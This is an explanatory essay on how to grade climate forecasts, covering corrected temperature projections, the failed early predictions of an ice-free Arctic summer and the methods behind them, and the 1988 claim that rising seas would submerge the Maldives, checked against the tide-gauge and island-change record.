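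Ten of the 17 projections passed the first test and 14 passed the second. Five passed only after the correction, including Hansen's Scenarios A and B. Scenario C and a 1971 projection by Rasool and Schneider failed both tests.

A 1970 projection by the climatologist J. Murray Mitchell, by contrast, passed the first test and failed the second. Its temperatures were among the most accurate, but apparently because two errors cancelled out. Like other models of its time, it left out the delay in warming caused by the oceans, which made the climate respond too strongly. It also left out greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too weak.

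Critics can object that correcting a projection afterwards lets the forecaster off, because people lived through the actual 1990s and a forecaster who can always blame the inputs can never be shown to be wrong. As with RCP 8.5, this is a fair complaint against anyone who left out the condition, and for them the 54 per cent error stands. It is weaker as a complaint about the method. Hausfather and colleagues applied one formula to every projection, with forcing estimates that did not come from the old models, and Mitchell's projection passed before the correction but failed after it. They also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than predicting no change. The average was 0.69 both before and after the correction, so the correction did not make the group as a whole look more skilful.

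There are better reasons for caution. A projection with wide uncertainty can pass easily, and the corrected skill score for the IPCC's 2001 report could be anywhere from −0.13 to 0.98. "No change" is also an easy baseline to beat in a warming world. The formula works badly when the forcing levels off, as in Scenario C, because the oceans keep warming for years afterwards. Gavin Schmidt, a co-author of the study, works at the NASA institute that produced Hansen's model, although the team published its data and code for anyone to check.

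Later updates are limited. The IPCC's *Assessing past projections of global temperature change*, a chart in its 2021 report, extends the temperatures to 2020 for a selection of the projections, but its forcing data stop in 2017. A pseudonymous commenter under Gavin's 2025 post tried the method on a 1992 IPCC projection that was not among the 17. The projection implied a response of about 1.9°C. The commenter's figures for 1990 to 2024, 0.8°C of warming and a forcing increase of about 1.8 watts per square metre, give 1.6°C. That would make the projection slightly too sensitive, much like Hansen's, though a blog comment can't replace a full update.

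### How to grade a warning

Someone who warns of a 5 per cent risk expects nothing to happen 19 times out of 20, but the warning can still be worth heeding. If a precaution costs 1 million dollars and the disaster would cost 100 million, a 5 per cent risk is an expected loss of 5 million, so the precaution is worth the money if it works.

A single non-event is therefore weak evidence about a forecast. Suppose one expert puts the risk of a disaster at 5 per cent and another puts it at 0.1 per cent. If the disaster doesn't happen, that barely favours the second expert, because the first gave a 95 per cent chance of no disaster and the second gave 99.9 per cent. A long series of forecasts provides stronger evidence. If somebody issues 60 unrelated warnings of 5 per cent each, and those figures are right, the chance that none comes true is under 5 per cent. So if none does, we should start to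 suspect exaggeration.

Some people warn every year that a disaster could happen, disregard the years when it doesn't, and claim to have predicted it when it finally does. If no outcome could have counted against the warning, it deserves no credit as a forecast when the disaster happens, though it may have been good advice.

A warning can still have good grounds. Heuzé and Jahn do well here because they published the number of simulations behind their title and said they aimed to raise awareness. They also reported that in all nine of the fast simulations, the ice area had already fallen to 3.39 million square kilometres, the lowest daily figure of 2023, by 31 July of the ice-free year. If the first ice-free day comes after a July that ended with much more ice than that, their account of how it would happen will have failed.

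The wording of a small risk matters as well. In one of eight experiments in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025), 481 people in the UK read a scientist's statement either that an outcome was "unlikely" or that there was "a small possibility" of it. Both groups put the probability at around 20 per cent, but 48 per cent of those who read "unlikely" thought the scientist was disagreeing with colleagues, against 22 per cent of those who read "a small possibility". Juanchich and colleagues also cite a computer game in which players were less inclined to evacuate when told that a landslide was "unlikely" than when told there was "a small probability" of one. Someone giving a warning therefore has good reason to prefer "a small possibility" to "unlikely", but a checker should assign both the same probability.

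### When action averted the outcome

People who warned of a disaster often say afterwards that it did not happen because everyone listened. Sometimes they are right, and the ozone layer is the clearest case. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would release chlorine high in the atmosphere and destroy ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to limit CFCs, in 1987 and later tightened it. Chlorine in the upper atmosphere peaked in the 1990s and has slowly declined since, and the ozone layer has begun to recover.

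The plea holds here because there is evidence for it besides the absence of a disaster. The warning named a cause in advance, the treaty restricted it, and measurements show that it then diminished. Some of the damage had already happened, and aircraft flying through the depleted air in 1987 found the chlorine compounds that the theory required. Without evidence of this kind, the absence of a disaster doesn't show that acting on the warning prevented one. The plea also needs an estimate of what would have happened if nobody had acted, preferably from someone other than the person making it.

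The same treaty partly excuses Hansen. His team designed its scenarios in 1983, before the treaty existed, and Gavin calculates that overestimating CFCs accounts for almost all of the excess forcing in Scenario B. This doesn't excuse the model's extra sensitivity. It also doesn't fully excuse how Hansen presented the scenarios when he testified in June 1988, because governments had signed the treaty nine months earlier.

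CFCs are also greenhouse gases, and Jahn and colleagues report that phasing them out delayed the first ice-free Arctic summer by about ten years. That delay doesn't excuse the failed predictions, made in the late 2000s, that the ice would soon be gone, because the treaty was already two decades old and had affected the ice trends those predictions extrapolated. Carbon dioxide kept rising afterward, so no later action explains why the ice is still there.

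## Arctic summer sea ice: the predicted dates and the record

In September 2007 the Arctic's summer ice shrank far below any earlier level in the satellite record. Over the next few years several scientists and politicians gave dates by which the remaining summer ice could disappear, some only four or five years away. The table lists the best-known claims alongside the lowest daily extent in NSIDC's record for the years in question.

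| Who and when | Role | Claim | Due | Lowest extent then (million sq km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wieslaw Maslowski, October 2007 | originator | a "blue Arctic Ocean in summers" | 2013 | 5.1 |
| Jay Zwally, December 2007 | originator | at the current rate, could be nearly ice-free at the end of summer | 2012 | 3.4 |
| Al Gore, December 2007 | relay | summer ice could be gone "in as little as 7 years" | 2014 at the earliest | 5.0 |
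| Al Gore, 2008 | relay | ice cap "may well be completely gone in five years" | 2013 | 5.1 |
| John Kerry, August 2009 | relay | scientists project an ice-free summer | 2013 | 5.1 |
| Al Gore, 14 December 2009 | relay | 75 per cent chance of completely ice-free summer months within five to seven years | 2014 to 2016 | 4.2 |
| Maslowski, 2010 and 2012 | originator | nearly ice-free by 2016 ± 3 years | 2013 to 2019 | 4.2 |
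| Peter Wadhams, about 2012 to 2014 | originator | ice-free summer | 2015 | 4.4 |
| James Anderson, 2018 | originator | practically no chance of any permanent ice afterwards | 2022 | 4.7 |

The Arctic is usually considered ice-free when it has less than 1 million square kilometres of sea ice, and no summer has come within 2 million of that threshold. The closest was 2012, the year that Zwally, a NASA scientist, had named in his prediction. Three of the predictions were for 2013, and that summer ended with 50% more ice than the one before.

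The claims vary in strength. Zwally said the Arctic could be nearly ice-free in summer if the ice kept shrinking at the 2007 rate. Kerry, then a US senator, dropped both the "could" and the "nearly". Anderson, a Harvard chemist, came closest to certainty. Anderson's instruments had flown on the 1987 mission into the depleted ozone over Antarctica, so a scientist who had played a distinguished part in one successful warning still made a bad forecast in another field.

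Specialists could mix up the dates too. *How Soon Will We See a Sea-Ice-Free Summer Arctic?*, an abstract for a scientific meeting, links Zwally with 2013 and the Naval Postgraduate School, where Maslowski worked, with 2012. The press reports gave the two dates the other way round.

### Gore, Maslowski and the 75 per cent

Gore told the Copenhagen summit that "these figures are fresh" and attributed them to Maslowski's reading of some models. The next day, *Inconvenient truth for Al Gore*, by Devlin, Webster and Naughton in The Times of London, quoted Maslowski as saying it was "unclear to me how this figure was arrived at". Maslowski also objected that the projection was for "near-ice-free conditions", while Gore had said "completely ice-free" (Telegraph, quoted in Henig and Bank, 2009, *Palin vs. Gore Climate Showdown*).

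Gore's office first said that Maslowski had used 75 per cent as a "ballpark figure" in a conversation with Gore several years earlier. On 16 December, it then issued a formal correction saying that Gore "misspoke" and had meant nearly ice-free, according to Devlin (2009), in *Al Gore tries to cool 'climate spin' by correcting claims*. The office stood by its choice of source, saying that the Navy's researchers had unique access to ice measurements from submarines. Maslowski still denied providing the 75 per cent figure.

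Both accounts of the number could be true. Maslowski may have mentioned it in conversation and left it out of the material sent for the speech. But if the office was right, the 75 per cent figure was already years old by the time of the speech. It also applied to whatever period the two men had discussed, and can't simply be reused for 2014 or 2016.

Some people thought Gore had been badly treated. HuffPost's *Firestorm in the Arctic*, a contributor's post written within days, pointed out that Gore had named his source, Maslowski, and that journalists had not checked Maslowski's earlier statements. The New York Times had reported Maslowski's date of 2013 two years earlier, and he had discussed it in a March 2008 interview with the campaign group Beyond Zero Emissions. The post argued that an estimate of five to seven years from 2009 was conservative compared with 2013.

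The interview is weaker evidence than it looks, because the claim that the ice would be completely lost by 2013 appears in the broadcaster's introduction. In the transcript, Maslowski answers "That is correct" to a rambling question about whether 2013 was "a possibility" and whether the loss would come in summer, so he confirms at most that it was possible.

The defence is strong on the date, though. Henig and Bank say that Maslowski had recently moved the projection back to 2020, but Hot Topic's *Feel floes gone by 2016* reported that only three months after Copenhagen he showed a conference a slide that read "ice-free fall by 2016 (±3yrs uncertainty)". Gore's whole window lies inside that range. Gore therefore relayed the timing fairly, but he overstated how much ice would go and attached a probability that Maslowski disowned. He had also picked an outlier. According to Devlin, most researchers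 then expected nearly ice-free summers in 20 to 30 years. Jim Overland, an oceanographer at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), called the claim "an exaggeration that opens the science up to criticism from sceptics", in a Times passage reprinted by the Danish blog Punditokraterne.

The Copenhagen claim of December 2009 gave a range of five to seven years, so it fell due between December 2014 and December 2016. Critics often give the date as 2013, and Putterman nevertheless rated a Facebook post with that date "Mostly True". The year may come from Gore's remark at the opening of a German museum in 2008, which did point to 2013, and critics who use that date should quote that remark. Five days before the Copenhagen speech, Gore also told MSNBC that 40 per cent of the ice cap had gone and that the rest was expected to go "completely within the next decade". Henig and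 Bank showed that the 40 per cent figure was already out of date. It matched the ice loss in 2007, but by September 2009 the ice was only 24 per cent below its 1979–2000 average.

### A straight line through the volume

Gavin explains that Maslowski got the early dates by taking the ice volume his model had calculated for past years and extending its decline in a straight line. The model was one of the most detailed ice models of the time, which made the dates sound as if advanced physics had produced them.

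*The Future of Arctic Sea Ice* (2012), by Maslowski, Clement Kinney and colleagues, reports that the Arctic lost 1,120 cubic kilometres of ice a year between 1996 and 2007, according to a summary in Resilience's *Death Spiral Watch*. Less than 9,000 cubic kilometres remained in October and November 2007. At that rate of loss, the remaining ice would last about eight years. The paper gives nine, "or until 2016 ± 3 years".

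The paper's next sentence, which is less well known, says that the estimate has "high uncertainty" and provides "a lower bound" for the date. So 2016 was meant as roughly the earliest year, not the most likely one. That makes the claim hard to grade, because a reader can't tell from a lower bound with a margin of three years either way whether an icy 2020 would count as a miss.

Ahmed (2013) printed the caveat in full in the Guardian, but the headline said that the US Navy predicted an ice-free summer by 2016, and the article credited the date to a sophisticated new model. Pidcock (2013), in *Could Arctic summers be sea ice-free in three years' time?*, asked Maslowski about these claims. He replied that the new model had not yet produced any date, that 2016 came from the older method of extending past trends, and that it was "not 'the US Navy prediction'".

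Maslowski's definition of "ice-free" was also unusual. In 2010 Maslowski told Joseph Romm, the climate blogger behind ThinkProgress' *Arctic death spiral*, that it meant a fall of more than 80 per cent in summer ice volume from the 1979–2000 baseline, and that some ice could survive north of Greenland and eastern Canada into the 2020s. The projection did much better by that measure. One leading reconstruction showed that September volume fell 75 per cent between 1979 and 2011, and it fell further in 2012, so the Arctic may have come very close to Maslowski's threshold that year. But ice still covered 3.4 million square kilometres of sea at the 2012 minimum, which few people would have pictured when they heard "ice-free".

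The reconstruction, called PIOMAS, is a University of Washington computer model that uses past weather and satellite observations of ice cover to calculate how thick the ice must have been. Wadhams, a Cambridge professor, and a campaign group called the Arctic Methane Emergency Group used its figures too, but fitted an exponential curve, which fell faster and faster and reached zero in about 2015. At a Royal Society workshop in 2014, Gavin asked Wadhams whether the extrapolation had any physical basis. Wadhams said it did not, but remained confident that the following summer would be ice-free.

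### The same method, a century apart

Applying the straight-line method to extent shows how much depends on the choice of quantity. Maslowski and colleagues report that between 1979 and 2002 September extent fell by about 16 per cent while the modelled thickness fell by about 44 per cent. Volume is area times thickness, so the share of the volume that remained was roughly:

0.84 × 0.56 = 0.47

The ice had thus lost 53 per cent of its volume in 23 years. If it kept losing the same number of cubic kilometres a year, it would be gone by about 2022. Its extent fell by 16 per cent of the starting value over the same 23 years, and the same straight-line projection gives a date of about 2123.

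The projections for volume and extent can't both be right, because ice with no volume has no extent. Either extent had to collapse in the final years or the loss of volume had to slow down. Maslowski and colleagues had a reason to expect extent to collapse. As ice thins, larger areas become thin enough to melt away in a single summer, so extent should start to fall faster. The decline in extent did steepen, from 6.5 per cent a decade for the years up to 2001 to 10.2 per cent for the years up to 2007.

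Even at the steeper rate, the ice would not fall below 1 million square kilometres until about 2053. September extent in 2007 was about 4.3 million square kilometres, and a loss of 10.2 per cent of the 1979–2000 average each decade is about 72,000 square kilometres a year. The earlier rate gives 2079, so six more years of data brought the date forward by 26 years. Part of the gap between 2053 and 2016 comes from the choice of years. The volume line started in 1996, and an extent line fitted only to those years of steep decline would also give an earlier date, though still well after 2016. *Forecasting the underlying potential governing the time series of a dynamical system* (2012) found a similar contrast with a more elaborate statistical method. It traced the 2016 date to extrapolated PIOMAS data, while its own forecast, from trends in ice area, put the complete loss of summer ice in the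 2030s.

### Why the line had to bend

The people who produced the PIOMAS figures objected to this use of them. In a 2012 guest post on RealClimate, Schweiger, Lindsay and Bitz argued that a good fit to past data doesn't justify extrapolating a curve without a physical reason for its shape.

The decline in ice will probably slow as it approaches zero, but straight-line, quadratic and exponential projections all reach zero without slowing. Thin ice insulates the sea less well than thick ice, so more heat escapes in winter and more water freezes, which partly makes up for the summer's loss. Winds also push ice against the northern coast of Greenland, where it piles up and persists. Schweiger and colleagues therefore expected the decline in volume to flatten as the remaining ice thinned. They tried an S-shaped curve, which does flatten, but even that gave a much earlier date than the climate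 model they compared it with.

Their second objection was that internal variability makes an extrapolated date unreliable. They took several runs of one climate model that differed only in that variability, fitted an S-shaped curve to each run for the years 1979 to 2011, and extended the curves. The curves went in "vastly different" directions. Since 33 years of simulated data can't fix the date, the same length of real data can't either, and Maslowski's line used only twelve years.

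### What other specialists said at the time

It was reasonable to distrust the climate models in 2007. That year Julienne Stroeve and colleagues found that few or none of the simulations prepared for the IPCC's new report lost September ice as fast as satellites had recorded. According to Carbon Brief's *Do we know when the Arctic will be sea ice free*, the IPCC's worst case was ice-free summers by the end of the century. A 2009 review concluded that the melting had "far exceeded" the models' worst-case projections. Maslowski also thought the models melted the ice too slowly, and Satterfield (2007), in *New Study on Arctic Sea Ice*, reports Maslowski telling a scientific meeting that they underestimated the heat that ocean currents bring into the Arctic.

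This was a good argument that the ice would go sooner than the models projected. It didn't show that the ice would go by 2013. Schweiger and colleagues noted in 2012 that every published projection fell between 2037 and the end of the century, and that earlier dates appeared only in conference talks, the media, blogs and testimony to the UK parliament. (Maslowski's review paper appeared that same year.)

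In 2012 the Met Office told a parliamentary committee that nobody could reliably predict an ice-free Arctic by extending a few years' trend in ice volume. A Met Office witness had also rejected the idea that 75 per cent of the volume had gone, but Seymour Laxon, whose centre was analysing data from a new satellite, reported losses since 2003 at least as large as those in PIOMAS. Arctic News' *UK Met Office keeps downplaying significance of events in the Arctic* (2012) quotes this evidence to criticise the Met Office. The blog has a point about the volume, but the Met Office's warning about extrapolation, which the blog disputed, has proved correct.

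Overland and Muyin Wang compared three approaches in *When will the summer Arctic be nearly sea ice free?* (2013). Extrapolating the trend in ice volume put a nearly ice-free summer at 2020 or earlier. Assuming several more sudden losses like those of 2007 and 2012 gave 2030, plus or minus ten years, and a subset of climate models gave 2040 or later. The second estimate depends heavily on how often large losses occur. If one occurred every five years, the ice would be nearly gone by 2028, according to Carbon Brief's *Arctic summers could be nearly ice free by 2050*, but no summer since 2012 has set a new record low. Mark Serreze of NSIDC told Pidcock in 2013 that an essentially ice-free summer by 2016 was "extremely unlikely", but that the ice could be lost as early as 2030.

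Romm bet $1,000 against James Annan, William Connolley and Brian Schmidt that, by the end of 2020, the ice extent would fall below 10 per cent of the 1979–2000 average minimum in NSIDC's data, or roughly 0.7 million square kilometres. Two volcanic eruptions on the scale of Pinatubo in 1991 would have cancelled the bet. The lowest extent before the deadline, in 2012, was about five times the threshold, so Romm lost. Romm had gathered that Maslowski would have preferred a bet on volume, which again shows how much the choice of measure mattered. The bet specified a quantity, a data source, a threshold, a deadline and an exception, which is more than most of the predictions in the table did.

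### The record to September 2026

The annual minimum averaged 6.85 million square kilometres between 1979 and 1992, according to a release from the University of Colorado Boulder (2024). It fell to 4.2 million in 2007 and to 3.4 million in 2012, which remains the record low. The Met Office's figure of 3.99 million for the lowest September since 2007 is a monthly average from a different satellite index. Thoman reports that the minimum has been between 4.1 and 4.8 million in 15 of the 20 years since 2007.

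Arctic sea ice reached its 2026 minimum extent of 4.60 million square kilometres on 12 September. NSIDC treats years with very close values as tied, so it ranks 2026 as tied for tenth lowest with 2008, 2010 and 2025. Thoman, using the same data, ranks it as tied for 11th with 2025 alone. The summer was cool and stormy over the Arctic Ocean even though global air temperatures were at or near record highs, according to NSIDC's *"Stranger Things" in the 2026 Arctic* (2026).

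The 2026 summer minimum tied for tenth lowest on record and was nearly 15 per cent below that of any year before 2007. The 20 lowest minimums all occurred in the last 20 years, and the flat trend among them "does not indicate any kind of sea ice recovery", according to Climate.us' *Arctic sea ice 2026 summer minimum extent tied for 10th lowest* (2026).

The record therefore rules out the early dates. Those who expected the summer ice to disappear in the 2030s or later were right to reject 2013 and 2016, but their own predictions are still unconfirmed because those dates have not arrived.

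### Dates still to come

In a 2024 review, Jahn and colleagues put the first ice-free September, measured by monthly average, in the 2020s or 2030s at the earliest and considered it likely by 2050, whatever path emissions take. They expected such Septembers to become normal some time between 2035 and 2067. *Revisiting the Last Ice Area projections*, a 2025 paper, repeats those ranges. In *Observationally-constrained projections of an ice-free Arctic even under a low emission scenario*, Kim, Min and colleagues (2023) adjusted models to match satellite measurements of ice loss and found that September would become ice-free even with low emissions. But matching models to the trend in the central Arctic alone, where the ice should last longest, moves the average projected date of the first ice-free September under high emissions later, from 2044 to 2056.

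Diebold and Rudebusch's forecast in *Probability Assessments of an Ice-Free Arctic* (2019) is unusually easy to grade. They fitted a statistical model with a quadratic trend to sea ice extent and gave a probability of about 60 per cent that the first September below 1 million square kilometres would fall in the 2030s. That probability allows for random shocks and uncertainty about the curve's slope and bend, but not for the possibility that a quadratic is the wrong kind of curve. Schweiger and colleagues had included quadratics among the shapes they called unsuitable. The climate models in the same comparison gave an average date of 2068, even with very high emissions. If plenty of ice remains throughout the 2030s, the choice of curve will be the first thing to question.

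Anyone keeping a record of today's claims could enter them like this:

| Source | Event | Window | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A sea ice free summer Arctic within 30 years* | nearly ice-free summer | 2021 to 2043, median 2035 | none |
| Diebold and Rudebusch | first September average extent below 1 million sq km | 2030 to 2039 | about 60 per cent |
| Jahn and colleagues | first ice-free September average | by 2050 | "likely" |
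| Heuzé and Jahn | first day with ice area below 1 million sq km | within 10 years of conditions like 2023 | none; 34 of 366 simulations |

The first row is from *A sea ice free summer Arctic within 30 years* (2012), by Wang and Overland, and its 30 years run from 2007. Although the claim is not new, it belongs in the record because it lets readers grade the cautious specialists of 2012 alongside Wadhams. The slower of the two studies Gore cited in his Nobel speech belongs there too. According to Gore, it estimated that the summer ice could be gone in "less than 22 years", a period that ends in December 2029.

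Each entry also needs the publication date, the exact words and the version of the data. NSIDC's index is already on its fourth version, so the entry should allow for a successor if the fourth is discontinued. If a prediction gave no probability, that column should stay blank. That 34 of 366 simulations reached an ice-free day within six years does not mean the chance is 9 per cent, because the total depends partly on how many times each team ran its model. One model supplied 205 of the simulations, only two of which reached an ice-free day in that time, while another supplied ten, of which three did.

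Heuzé and Jahn's window needs the most care. Counted from 2023, the three to six years in their fastest simulations give a window of 2026 to 2029, and 2026 has already passed with plenty of ice. But they counted from the last year in which a simulation had at least as much ice at its minimum as the real Arctic had in 2023. The minimum extent in 2026 was larger than in 2023, so the count arguably restarts in 2026, which would move the start of the window to 2029. A checker should record both readings now, before 2029.

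Smithsonian magazine's headline for the study should have its own entry, listing 2027 as the earliest date, the magazine as the relay, and Heuzé and Jahn's caveat.

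## Rising seas: predicted flooding and the record

Melting Arctic sea ice barely raises sea level because the ice is already floating. Sea level rises mainly because water expands as it warms and glaciers and ice sheets on land melt into the ocean. Changes in the amount of water stored on land have a smaller effect, according to Carbon Brief's *The challenges in projecting future global sea levels*.

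Anyone who predicts that the sea will flood a particular place has to be right about how far the sea rises there, how the land responds, and what people build. Tide gauges and satellites measure sea level, old aerial photographs show whether a coast has moved, and surveys of harbours and sea walls show what people have added. A forecaster can predict the rise in sea level correctly and still be wrong about the flooding if, for instance, waves heap sand onto an island or a government raises the ground.

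### The Maldives "within the next 30 years"

In September 1988 the news agency AFP reported from the Maldives that a gradual rise in sea level was "threatening to completely cover" the nation's 1,196 small islands within 30 years. The report, printed in The Canberra Times as *Threat to Islands* (1988), attributes this to unnamed "authorities". Hussein Shihab, the director of environmental affairs, gave a much milder estimate of a 20 to 30 centimetre rise in the next 20 to 40 years, but warned that even this could be "catastrophic" for most islands, whose land was at most a metre above the sea. AFP added that the end could come sooner if drinking water ran out by 1992, "as predicted", but did not say who had predicted it.

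The predicted 30 years ended in 2018, and the Maldives is still above water. People now cite this online as evidence that climate change is unreal or exaggerated. One such post from March 2025 drew nearly 200,000 views, according to Science Feedback's *If sea levels are rising, why is the Maldives still above water?*

The opening claim doesn't follow from Shihab's estimate. Covering islands a metre high in 30 years would take a rise of 33 millimetres a year, while the fastest rise Shihab's figures allow, 30 centimetres in 20 years, is 15 millimetres a year. Thirty years is also the midpoint of 20 to 40, so the reporter may have taken the date from Shihab's estimate and attached it to a far more drastic outcome. (The AP's opening sentence about Noel Brown, a year later, was likewise blunter than Brown's own words.)

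A rise of 20 to 30 centimetres could still do great harm without submerging any islands. Spring tides in Huvadhoo, the country's largest atoll, measure about 0.96 metres, according to *Coral reef island shoreline change and the dynamic response* (Carruthers, East and colleagues, 2023). If that is the range from low to high water, the highest regular tides reach nearly half a metre above average sea level. An island one metre above average sea level then has about half a metre to spare, before counting waves, and the rise Shihab described would take up roughly half of that.

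### How far the sea rose

Carruthers and colleagues collect five local estimates of how fast the sea is rising. The estimates cover somewhat different periods, so the totals below assume that each rate held from 1988 onwards.

| Record | Rate (mm a year) | Rise 1988–2018 | Rise 1988–2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malé, tide gauge | 3.2 | 10 cm | 13 cm |
| Malé, satellites | 4.12 | 12 cm | 16 cm |
| Addu Atoll, tide gauge | 4.0 | 12 cm | 16 cm |
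| Addu Atoll, satellites | 3.07 | 9 cm | 12 cm |
| Huvadhoo Atoll, fossil corals | 4.24 | 13 cm | 17 cm |

The sea had therefore risen by about 9 to 13 centimetres by the end of the 30 years. By 2028, the last year that Shihab's estimate allows, it will probably have risen by 12 to 17 centimetres. The range becomes 14 to 17 centimetres if the final decade is calculated at the faster global average rate for 2014 to 2023, which was 4.7 millimetres a year.

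Shihab's estimate is too high even on the most lenient reading, 20 centimetres in 40 years. But that rate, 5 millimetres a year, is close to the average of 6 millimetres a year implied by the IPCC's 1990 projection of 66 centimetres by 2100 under high emissions, although the IPCC expected the rise to be slower at first.

The estimate could still prove correct, if only narrowly or briefly. The satellite rate for Malé has a margin of error of 1.22 millimetres a year, and at the top of that margin the 40-year rise would be 21 centimetres. Sea level also varies a good deal from year to year. In 2020 the sea around the Maldives reached the highest level on the tide gauge records, during an extreme phase of the Indian Ocean Dipole, a natural swing in ocean temperatures. *Sea-level rise and extreme Indian Ocean Dipole explain mangrove dieback* (Carruthers, Ersek and colleagues, 2024) puts the rise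 between 2017 and 2020 at about 30 millimetres a year, give or take 23. A similar swing in 2028 could briefly lift the sea past Shihab's 20 centimetres, so a fair test should use an average over several years.

### Islands that grow and shrink

Low atoll islands are piles of loose sand and gravel from the surrounding coral reef, and waves keep rearranging them. A rising sea therefore won't necessarily drown them steadily, as it would if the land were fixed.

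Carruthers and colleagues compared Royal Air Force photographs of Huvadhoo atoll from 1969 with satellite images from 2006 to 2019. They traced the edge of the vegetation on 49 islands and found that the shoreline had moved outwards on 53 per cent of them. An earlier study by Aslam and Kench measured the area of 184 islands in the same atoll and found that only 15 per cent had grown.

*Patterns of island change and persistence offer alternate adaptation pathways* (Kench, Ford and Owen, 2018) reports measurements of all 101 islands in Tuvalu, a Pacific nation that often appears in stories about drowning islands. The country's land area grew by 73.5 hectares, or 2.9 per cent, between 1971 and 2014, while the local sea rose by about 15 centimetres. The one island that vanished had covered 0.08 hectares. *Rapid human-driven undermining of atoll island capacity to adjust* (Duvat and Magnan, 2019)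 cites a tally of 709 islands across the Pacific and Indian Oceans, most of which were stable.

| Islands | Period | Grew | Stable | Shrank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 184 in Huvadhoo (Aslam and Kench) | 1969 to 2004–06 | 15% | 40% | 45% |
| 49 in Huvadhoo (Carruthers and colleagues) | 1969 to 2019 | 53% | 22% | 25% |
| 101 in Tuvalu (Kench and colleagues) | 1971 to 2014 | 72% | no such category | 28% |
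| 709 in two oceans (Duvat and Magnan) | recent decades | 15.5% | 73.1% | 11.4% |

The percentages depend heavily on method. Kench and colleagues counted any increase in area as growth, even one below 1 per cent, so many of their growing islands might count as stable under another method. The two Huvadhoo studies differ in the number of islands, the period, and whether they measured area or the position of the shore. Someone could cite the study of 49 islands as evidence of growth or the study of 184 as evidence of shrinkage. The larger sample seems the better guide to the atoll as a whole, at least up to 2006.

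None of these studies shows a nation disappearing, but they also don't show that rising seas make islands grow. Kench and colleagues attribute Tuvalu's growth mainly to waves and the supply of sediment. In 1972, for example, Cyclone Bebe threw large amounts of coral rubble onto the reef at Funafuti, and waves moved it ashore over the following decades. These processes can mask any effect of the rising sea. Small islands did worst in Tuvalu, and in the larger Huvadhoo sample, islands under 10 hectares tended to erode.

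### Land that people added

Some of the growth is artificial. Ten of the 49 islands that Carruthers and colleagues examined had reclaimed land, harbours or other human alterations, and the type of island was the only significant predictor of how its shoreline moved. About 26 of the 49 islands grew. Even if all ten altered islands were among them, about 16 of the other 39, or 41 per cent, grew as well. Reclamation could therefore account for a good part of the growth, but not all of it.

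Reclamation has spread quickly across the Maldives. Duvat and Magnan examined 608 islands and found that the number with reclaimed land rose from 123 to 186 between 2004–06 and 2014–16. Reclamation increased the land area of 16 inhabited islands by more than a quarter. A critic who cites the country's extra land as evidence that the sea poses no threat may therefore be citing land that was built by dredging. Kench and colleagues found no large-scale reclamation in Tuvalu during their study period, so that country's growth is much better evidence of how islands change on their own.

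The most ambitious Maldivian project is Hulhumalé, an artificial island beside the capital, Malé. Builders began pumping sand onto a submerged reef in 1997. The island now covers 4 square kilometres and stands about 2 metres above the sea, twice as high as Malé, according to NASA Earth Observatory's *Preparing for Rising Seas in the Maldives*. Its main purpose was to relieve crowding, but its designers also meant it to stay above water until at least 2100. If it is dry in 2100, that will be little evidence of whether sea level forecasts were right.

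Building can also weaken an island's natural defences. Sea walls stop waves from moving sediment ashore, and dredging damages the reef that produces it. According to Science Feedback, Duvat and Magnan's work suggests that more than a fifth of the inhabited islands can no longer adjust naturally. People can still live on these islands, but they may have to live below sea level and behind walls.

### Why a stable island can still flood

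A map of an island's outline doesn't show how high the ground is or how often waves wash over it. Flooding is one way an island gains height, because storm waves carry sand and gravel over the shore and leave them on top. This may save the island but ruin the houses on it. *Climate adaptation for a natural atoll island in the Maldives* treats this process as a way for islands to keep their height above a rising sea, but also notes the lack of reliable long-term predictions of flood risk.

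Fresh water is also vulnerable. Rain that soaks into an atoll island forms a lens, a shallow layer of fresh water floating on denser salt water. According to *Reef islands have continually adjusted to environmental change*, models indicate that flooding will become more frequent and that groundwater will probably turn salty, but those models assumed that islands keep the same size and height. Carruthers and colleagues relaxed that assumption, and in their simulations the lens grew by up to 65 per cent on islands that gained land and shrank by up to 50 per cent on islands that lost it. Growth can therefore help with water, but an average for the whole country would hide the losses on shrinking islands.

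The record sea level of 2020 showed that salt can do damage without any loss of land. Mangroves died back on about a quarter of the Maldivian islands that have them. Carruthers, Ersek and colleagues found chemical signs of salt stress in the dead wood, and the trees had died first in the lowest ground, where seawater collects. No large storm or cyclone had struck beforehand, and local human causes are unlikely because trees died on uninhabited islands as well as inhabited ones. A natural swing in sea level triggered the dieback, but it came on top of several decades of rising seas.

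The past few decades may also be a poor guide to the next few. Kench and colleagues expect Tuvalu's larger islands to last through the coming century, but they say it is unclear whether islands could keep their size if the sea rose by 7.4 millimetres a year, the rate projected for very high emissions. *Paleorecords inform the limits of Indo-Pacific coral reef survival*, published in 2026, gives a probability above 90 per cent that reefs fail to keep growing upwards once the local sea rises faster than 5.3 millimetres a year. Sea-level rise will probably pass that rate within about 35 years.

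We can now grade the 1988 report part by part:

| Claim | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The sea could cover the whole country | 2018 | did not happen, or come close |
| The sea will rise 20 to 30 cm | 2008 to 2028 | 6 to 8 cm by 2008; probably 12 to 17 cm by 2028 |
| That rise could be catastrophic for most islands | once the sea has risen 20 cm | not yet tested |
| Lack of drinking water could end the country sooner | from 1992 | did not happen; the population has since doubled |

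The projection in the "catastrophic" row is conditional, so it can't be tested until its condition holds. At the rates above, sea-level rise would reach 20 centimetres between about 2035 and 2053. Even then, people would have to agree on what counts as a catastrophe, which AFP's report does not define.

### Gore's 20 feet

Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* has a famous image of a future flood spreading over Florida, Shanghai and Manhattan. The British government sent the film to state secondary schools in 2007. Stuart Dimmock, a father and school governor, asked the High Court in London to declare this unlawful, because the law forbids schools to promote partisan political views.

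Mr Justice Burton (2007), in *Dimmock v Secretary of State for Education & Skills*, allowed schools to show Gore's film if teachers received a revised guidance note. He agreed with the government's expert that Gore's account of the causes and likely effects of climate change was "broadly accurate", but he also listed nine "errors", judged against the IPCC's 2007 report and the expert's evidence. He kept the word "errors" in quotation marks and explained that the hearing did not analyse the scientific questions. Newspaper stories about a judge finding nine errors in the film were therefore largely misleading, although they gave the right number.

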